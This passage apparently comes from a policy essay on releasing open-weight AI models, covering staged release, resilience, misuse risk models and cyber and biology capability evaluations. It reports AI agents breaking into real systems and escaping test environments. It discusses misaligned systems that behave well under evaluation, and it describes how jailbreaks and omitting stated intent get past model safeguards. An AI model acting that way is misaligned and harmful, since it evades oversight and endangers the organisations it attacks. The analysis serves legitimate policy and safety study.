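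With good evidence, this rule and the precautionary one would often lead to the same decision. Suppose an open-weight model would save 1,000 lives through better medical advice but might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If the probability of the epidemic is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives, and publishing the model looks right. If it is one in 100, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, and publishing looks wrong. When nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth, Brooks's rule lets the developer publish and Häggström's does not. A mistake under Brooks's rule may kill a million people, while a mistake under Häggström's means that 1,000 people die for lack of medical advice, and it may be repeated with the next harmless model.

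In August 2025, Brooks pointed to gaps in the evidence. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which described expert disagreement about losing control of AI and left open whether AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders. He concluded that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose strict limits, but by May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they expected AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

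They use the history of encryption to defend a similar presumption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and policy changes later removed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The inventors of encryption could not have met a requirement to prove that criminals would never benefit from it.

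In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle applies to predictions of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate the odds. However, the people exposed to a risk could make the same complaint, because publishing an AI model imposes on them the consequences of the developer's belief that it is harmless, which they can reasonably reject.

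Brooks concedes that the weakest point of permission by default is that publication may be irreversible. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after a release, a regulator can restrict the next model but not the one already released. Encryption software was also hard to recall, but nobody could have used it to design a virus. Permission by default is therefore much easier to defend for a model whose worst uses would do limited damage.

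Brooks would accept requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release and explain their decision in writing. This would leave fewer cases without evidence, though developers could still publish if the evaluators couldn't reach a conclusion. Some campaigners want more freedom than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that no law can let everyone publish any open model in all circumstances and also deal with catastrophic risks. He is right about an unconditional exemption, but Brooks would allow restrictions once the evidence is strong enough.

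Brooks's rule mainly protects people from needless restrictions and from depending on a few firms. It deals with misuse only where someone can demonstrate the danger in time, and it offers little protection against a misaligned system that behaves well during evaluation.

### Resilience

Measures such as blocking payments are part of a broader strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, which means strengthening a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan summarises their advice for policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

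Supporters of spreading AI widely doubt that nonproliferation can last. Many organisations know how to build capable models, training keeps getting cheaper, and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. They also think nonproliferation is dangerous while it lasts, because everyone's safety depends on a single barrier. If a spy steals the weights or a hostile state trains its own model, a hospital that relied on that barrier has no other protection. With fewer models, more people would probably also depend on the same one and share its weaknesses. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

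Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience is computer security. When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, governments did not keep people off it. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster. Their tools included fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers find far more flaws than a human could, and attackers can download them too, but defenders had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for biology. A terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so checks on orders for synthetic DNA can help whether or not the terrorist has used AI.

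The transition to the internet was painful, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Their own theory raises a larger difficulty for their case. They expect AI to transform the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to change how they work. That includes hospitals and power companies, but, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change. A model that everyone receives on the same day may therefore help attackers before it helps the organisations they target.

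They accept that restrictions might help in the short run and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A hospital with outdated software remains vulnerable even if someone could have paid to update it. Their argument gives governments a strong reason to strengthen defences now, but a weaker reason to release a dangerous capability before doing so.

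Narayanan and Kapoor have revised parts of their position. Their May 2026 essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. By their account, Thompson accepts their view of jobs but thinks that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. They don't rule out such action, but they ask for a stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies instead of criminals, or bypasses the ordinary lawmaking process.

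The clearer change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even then, because many limits on AI's power come from laws and institutions that better design cannot remove. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. In November, he and Kapoor joined Bommasani in founding a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

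They still support resilience, which they now say "must become central", with the alignment of AI systems as only one defence among several. But if AI suddenly improved much faster, hospitals and power companies could run out of time to prepare. The 2025 essay had already admitted that open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, and it advised governments to be ready to change course.

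Resilience works best against misuse and accidents that leave people able to recover. The 2025 guide extends it to slower, more diffuse harms, such as the effects of AI companions on their users. But resilience could not undo a takeover that left no survivors. To prevent one, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on organisations adopting technology gradually and rejecting systems that misbehave. In their example, if a robot sent to get paperclips ignored traffic laws to get them faster, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This process would catch a clumsy system, but perhaps not one that behaved well until it had gained power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct.

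### Dispersing power

Even if nonproliferation worked perfectly, somebody would have to decide who gets access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who may work on the most advanced AI and which research they may do. He gives the example of Anthropic, which adopted a policy that could secretly make its AI's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming the decision was its to make, because he thinks good intentions are no substitute for a system of government.

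Brooks worries about a similar problem in the economy, which he calls digital feudalism. He expects that if the best models stay closed, workers, small businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies for tools they can neither inspect nor adapt.

Both are concerned with the concentration of power, and neither claims that spreading AI would prevent misuse or make a misaligned system obey. Konwinski takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, where independent scientists could use advanced models and enough computing power to study them. This would let more researchers work without a private company's permission, but would not require publishing every model's weights.

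## The case for spreading some capabilities and holding back others

Konwinski would give scientists special access, and people who hold a third position apply the same approach more generally. They judge whether a particular group of people should have a particular capability at a particular time. They see little point in approving or condemning the spread of "AI" as a whole, because the same model may be able to explain a tax form, plan an election campaign and break into a bank.

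Whether releasing a model does more good than harm can depend on who gets it and when. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software (the numbers here are invented). If only the companies that maintain the software have it, it prevents 50 break-ins a year and causes 2, because a few employees abuse it, for a net reduction of 48. If everyone gets it at once, it prevents 80 and causes 200, a net increase of 120. If everyone else gets it a year after the companies, when they have repaired most of the flaws, it prevents 80 and causes 20, a net reduction of 60. The best of these plans is the third, a staged release, in which a developer gives access first to a few vetted users and widens it as evidence of safety comes in.

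### Sorting the capabilities

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes rules for who should have which AI capabilities, to reduce the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. It recommends making most capabilities public and giving the dangerous ones to several parties who can watch one another. Terrorists and hostile states could use a dangerous capability if it were public, and if only one person had it, nobody else might be able to stop that person. The rules, which the paper describes as preliminary, are for AI that surpasses the top human experts.

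| Capability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General intellectual work and strategy, such as legal work, forecasting and political advice | The public, wherever possible | It is mostly useful, and a single user could outmanoeuvre everyone else |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | First the people who secure critical systems, then others | Defenders can repair the flaws before attackers find them |
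| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and testing institutes | A few executives could otherwise give future models hidden loyalties |
| Weapons research | A few developers, with several government bodies watching | Public access would arm attackers, and sole control would help a coup |

A brilliant political adviser would help a would-be dictator much less if his opponents had one too, which is a reason to share strategy freely. The same reasoning doesn't apply to weapons, because a second group with a deadly virus makes the first no less dangerous. Davidson and colleagues make one main exception for strategy, in case AI becomes so persuasive that it would destabilise society if everyone had it.

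Computer security falls in between, because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it and could keep it secret and exploit it instead. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several people to monitor even the defenders.

### Four attempts in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model, for defensive use only, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

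Anthropic then widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By August it was offering two versions of a newer model, Claude Fable 5 with cybersecurity safeguards and Mythos 5 without them. Only vetted organisations could get Mythos 5. In October it created three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

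The Chinese company Z.ai tried something similar with a model whose weights it meant to publish. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security tests and strengthen safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. But Z.ai can check users only on its own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. The delay could still give Z.ai a reason to cancel the release before then.

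Moonshot tried to weaken the capability itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage that rewarded the model for completing tasks. The company removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It then tested whether the model could use recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel to make them run code of its choosing, giving it a short hint and three attempts at each task. A version trained with the security material and exercises left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the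 released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

How much the lost sixth matters depends on the attack. Suppose real flaws are as hard as those in the test, and success with one doesn't affect the chance of success with another. If an attacker needs only one of three flaws to work, the chance of success would fall from 99.9% to 99.3%. If the attack needs five flaws to work in a row, it would fall from 61% to 35%.

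Anthropic went further on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous uses. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The training delay left current models available, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and pausing new releases doesn't take current models away from existing customers either.

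### Who gets in

Z.ai objected to how Anthropic restricted Mythos. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, likewise expected Project Glasswing to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage.

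Anthropic can reply that these organisations protect many other people. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a village school that runs Windows becomes safer without using Mythos. For most of the partners that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a developer can admit only 200 organisations, these are sensible ones to choose. But the school may also rely on a local supplier's software that no partner will check. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, so the first 200 organisations are at most one in a thousand of those who will need them.

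Safeguards can also keep a defender from getting help in an emergency. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading American models refused to help the company investigate, so it used Z.ai's earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2. A vetting scheme would have helped only if Hugging Face already had access or could have got it within hours.

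The choice of partners is also political. Anthropic presents Project Glasswing partly as a way to protect the United States and its allies, and says they must keep a decisive lead in AI. Other governments have good reason to prefer a model they can download. Anthropic could reply that it can't safely give a hacking tool to a state that might use it for attacks, but the people who live there still need hospitals that are protected from cyberattacks.

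### Who decides

A developer that restricts a model usually also judges how dangerous it is. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. The company trained a version to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and published gpt-oss's weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and no common standard required any of the three companies to do more.

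Comparing a new model with existing ones is also a weak standard. Moonshot's rule is that its open weights should not advance AI's hacking abilities, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the permitted level of danger rises whenever a closed developer makes progress, even if hospitals are no better defended. And a closed model that refuses to attack a hospital is less useful to a criminal than an equally able model without safeguards. To judge marginal risk, Moonshot should compare its model with what criminals can already use. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore added little on this measure, but the unfiltered version would have exceeded what people could already download.

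The political commentator Dave Karpf doubts that companies should police themselves at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose on news of the release pause. Restraint may therefore hurt a developer less than people assume, but a company could also announce it to please investors.

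Amodei wants governments, not just companies, involved in the decision. In June he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Outsiders can already do some of this testing quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability before that date. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

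Such a test shows a government what a model can do, but someone still has to decide what is too dangerous and have the power to stop a release. Petropoulos and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that some weights might in future be available only to verified users. In October, China proposed export controls on particular capabilities. They would ban exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restrict tools that find flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

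### Cutting out only the dangerous part

This approach assumes that developers can separate what they share from what they withhold, and the evidence from hacking is discouraging. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a developer may not be able to remove them without making the model a worse programmer. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model also became more than twice as good as its predecessor at turning them into attacks. The company had not intended this, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot's filtering removed only part of its model's hacking ability, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing part back in.

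Supporters of the approach can argue for separating users instead. With Fable and Mythos, the developer gives the same model to two groups and blocks dangerous requests from one. This works only if the model stays closed, and the classifiers have to distinguish a criminal looking for a way into a hospital's computers from the hospital's own technician doing the same thing. Anthropic says it is hard to make safeguards both strong and precise enough.

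The separation doesn't have to be perfect, since a partial barrier still stops some attacks, as the five flaws show. But the more a dangerous ability depends on general skill, the more a developer has to choose between withholding a useful model and releasing a dangerous one. AI research poses the same problem. Davidson and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell someone who is building a hidden loyalty into a model from an auditor who is testing whether it can be done. They suggest allowing such work, recording it and having people review it afterwards, which is reasonable if a reviewer can still undo the damage.

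### What defenders did with the time

Even a well-designed delay helps only if defenders use it to repair flaws. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of these to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. Anthropic said the number was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some repair flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

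Anthropic expected its scans to turn up nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, even if the model found nothing more. Maintainers would need a year to fix them at 75 a week. They probably have less time than that, because in June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models usually follow closed ones within months.

Companies that own their code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So a delay can help a lot where someone has the authority and staff to make repairs, but it helps much less with software that depends on volunteers.

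Z.ai's two-week delay looks very short by comparison. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average, and users then still had to install the updates. Two weeks may be enough time to test a model, but not for others to prepare for it.

Developers could end a delay when repairs are done instead of on a set date, and pay for more of the repairs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, although repair turned out to be the bottleneck. The free use also supports some repairs, because many partners have the model write them.

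### Risks that vetting doesn't reach

Staged release works best against misuse, particularly when an attacker needs a rare capability and defenders can use a head start. It does little about everyday harm. A scheme that sorts capabilities by how much damage an attacker could do will let everyone have medical advice, even if the advice is often wrong. Moonshot reported that the rate of false claims on its own stress test had fallen from 23.4% to 8.3%, but its stated rule for publishing weights concerns hacking.

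Judging capabilities one at a time also misses the gradual effects of mass adoption. A developer might be right to approve legal research, policy analysis and forecasting individually, yet a ministry could still end up unable to work without them. These are the abilities Davidson and colleagues would spread most widely.

Checking users also does little to protect against a misaligned system, since the user isn't at fault. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. A developer can reduce this danger by treating its own staff as the first stage of a release, as Anthropic did when it restricted internal use of a model.

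Whether withholding a capability concentrates power depends on who keeps it. A developer that denies a model to the public but uses it freely may gain the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear most. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access like that of its employees. Davidson and colleagues would also give this access to government officials and legislators from all major parties.

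## Misuse: whether wider access helps attackers more than defenders

Vetting users makes most sense against misuse, because criminals can only misuse a model they can access. While a developer restricts a model to 500 of its own staff, only those people and anyone who steals it can misuse it. After five million downloads, some of the people who have it will almost certainly be criminals. Other risks depend less directly on who has access, since a misaligned system could do damage inside the company that built it, and a government could abuse a model that nobody else has.

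### A simple model of misuse

For any one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly

people with access × share who attempt harm × chance of success × damage per success

The numbers below are only an illustration. They compare offering a model as a closed service with publishing its weights, in a case where each break-in at a hospital costs $1 million.

| | Closed service | Open weights |
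|---|---|---|
| People with access | 50 million | 5 million |
| Share who attempt a break-in | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 6% | 10% |
| Successful break-ins | 6 | 20 |
| Damage | $6 million | $20 million |

The open-weight model has a tenth as many users as the closed service but causes more than three times the damage. Criminals make up a larger share of its users because nobody can close their accounts, and they succeed more often because they can remove its safeguards. Adding another 50 million office workers to the closed service would hardly change the result, because very few of them want to attack a hospital.

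Some of this damage would have happened without the new model. Suppose 100 people would have attacked hospitals with older tools and succeeded 5% of the time, doing $5 million of damage. The marginal risk is then $1 million for the closed service and $15 million for the open weights.

That result changes if the older tools include a similar open-weight model. If the same 200 attackers could already succeed 9% of the time, the new release would add only two break-ins a year, and its developer could truthfully say that it made little difference. The developers of earlier releases could say the same about theirs. But if five releases in a row each raise the chance of success by one percentage point, from 5% to 10%, each adds two break-ins a year and together they double the yearly total from 10 to 20.

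Defenders can also use the model. If hospitals use it to find and repair flaws, every attacker's chance of success falls. Because publishing the weights doubled the number of attackers, publication would reduce break-ins overall only if that chance fell from 5% to below 2.5%.

### What has changed since 2024

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for judging marginal risk. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots.) For scam emails, an analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, because a lone fraudster works differently from an intelligence service. She then finds out how common such scams already are and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, handle them. Next, she looks for evidence that open models make the problem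 worse. She also considers how easily people could improve the defences, and she states her assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and his co-authors applied these steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increased the danger, but not that the studies were wrong. An open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so could the internet. They accepted that some harms were new, such as fake sexual images of specific people.

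The six steps are still sensible, but the facts have changed. In 2024 models mainly supplied information, so a search engine was a natural comparison. A search engine can find an explanation of a software flaw, but the best models now also write an attack, test it and correct it until it works. Older open-weight models have also become part of the baseline, so a series of small marginal risks can add up unnoticed. Government institutes now test new models, so there is much better evidence about what the models can do, though still little about the harm they cause.

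Under the framework, a closed model can't be assumed safe either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses for every user, but until it does, the model may be nearly as useful to a criminal as an open one.

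### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The institute gave the models two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Some were meant for people with some technical background, and others for experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

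In the second test, a model had to carry out a whole 32-step attack by itself on a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older closed model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new.

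Open models therefore seem to be further behind at long attacks than at single tasks. But the institute considers the second test weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulated networks than the first test has tasks. These networks also had no defenders watching them, so a model that completes an attack there could still fail against a well-protected company. But a determined attacker might get better performance from the open models than the institute did, because the institute made no special effort to get the best out of them.

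The institute also found that, among tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 80 such tasks with the closed model or about 3,570 with the open one. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Attackers may do more damage with a cheap model that trails by several months than with a better one, because they can afford to try many more targets.

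The US government's CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6 from February, which puts it four months behind. When CAISI tested its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on real flaws in a web browser's code and didn't mention a malicious purpose. A criminal would therefore only have to leave out his purpose. Someone who runs the model on his own computers can also remove its tendency to refuse.

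### GLM-5.3 and the replies to Anthropic

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that the UK institute had observed. The institute declined to predict whether open models would catch up as quickly. The ExploitBench test gives a model flawed software and the patch that repairs it, then scores how powerful an attack the model can build. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for its next model, GLM-5.3, whose weights it published after a short delay. The comparison is rough because CAISI ran its own version of the test, but it suggests that an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months.

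In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers or governments come to distrust open-weight models, but other testers confirm that GLM-5.3 is highly capable. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI, which called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated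 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

The figures on safeguards matter less than they seem to, because even if GLM-5.3 had resisted all of Anthropic's attempts, a skilled criminal could still have downloaded it and trained it to stop refusing. Stronger safeguards would mainly have stopped people who lacked the skill or patience to do that, or who used the model through someone else's service.

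The main disagreement is about how much damage wider access causes. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders a reply he made a few weeks earlier to the alarm about open models. He had pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He had also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected a leak to increase hacking by accelerating existing trends, not to change the level of danger suddenly.

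A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called Black October. The affected software included GitLab, a platform where programmers store and develop code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions by hackers. Lambert still largely stands by his reply, but he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software.

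These events don't settle the argument. A disclosed flaw may be one that a defender found first, so a wave of disclosures could be a sign of progress. Criminals have long robbed cryptocurrency firms without AI. Lambert also stresses that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. So far, the evidence fits Lambert's acceleration better than a collapse of public infrastructure. However, two months is a short time to judge by, because intruders can stay hidden for much longer. Victims also rarely learn which model an attacker used.

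Fraud could grow even without software flaws to exploit. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to adapt open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams with very little human supervision. A fraudster who can keep up ten conversations might then keep up a thousand. The developer of a closed model could notice this and close the account, but nobody can cut off a model running on the fraudster's own computer. Software patches can't protect the victims either, though banks can delay suspicious payments.

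### What defenders gain

Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues accept. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3's strengths therefore suit defence somewhat better, because a defender can often repair a flaw without building an attack.

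*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About* (WIRED; republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for weaknesses in their software. Alongside the model, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers can also check confidential code without sending it to another company. Researchers can inspect the model's weights, which some kinds of safety research require.

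Open models can also help when closed ones refuse. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agent when closed models would not help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker. Such refusals are hard to avoid because an investigator has to show the model the same malicious code that an attacker would.

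Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. This is true if other organisations install them. The case shows that defenders need a model that won't refuse their requests, but not that everyone needs the weights, since a company vetted in advance could get the same help from a closed model. An open model may still be the only realistic option for a small firm that no developer has heard of.

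Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the patch. The patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examines this danger in 18 security patches for Firefox (an N-day is a known flaw that some users have not yet patched). The median time between a patch and the Firefox release that contained it was 19 days, which is fast, since businesses often take weeks or months to patch flaws.

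Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with a security flaw, and each month half of those still vulnerable install the repair. If human attackers need 60 days to turn the repair into an attack, 250 hospitals will still be vulnerable when they finish. If an AI model does it in two days, about 955 will be. Even if half of the vulnerable hospitals installed the repair every three days, about 630 would still be vulnerable after two days. The attacker doesn't need a better model than the defenders have, because he can find the flaw by studying their repair.

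Wider access may therefore help attackers more at first and defenders more later. A repaired flaw stays repaired, and if AI tools check new code before anyone uses it, there should eventually be fewer flaws to find. The harm in the early period depends largely on how quickly people install repairs. The UK institute describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. That period is four to seven months, but volunteers would have needed a year to repair the flaws Anthropic expected to find in open-source software.

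### Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

The worst misuse would probably involve biology, since an engineered disease could kill millions. People usually fear that AI will give an untrained person help that only an expert could give before. Two controlled studies published in 2026 tested this with volunteers and got different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks,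 and its members tended to get further before they failed.

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

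The most likely explanation is that AI can supply knowledge much more easily than practical skill. A novice who has the right answer may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. This supports the view that laboratory work remains an obstacle, but the first study is too small to show that AI doesn't help, because only a handful of people in each group completed the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

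Even a modest increase in the chance of success would matter. Suppose ten people try to start an epidemic each year, each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, and an epidemic would kill a million people. That makes 100 expected deaths a year. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, expected deaths would rise to 140, or to 262 at the top of the range. A trial of this size could not rule out such an effect.

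Both studies also used models that are now more than a year old, and neither tested people with some laboratory training, whom AI might help more. Both compared AI with the internet alone, so they didn't measure how much publishing a model's weights helps attackers when a closed service already exists. That added help depends on how reliably the closed service refuses dangerous requests.

### Why slow defences make irreversible release worse

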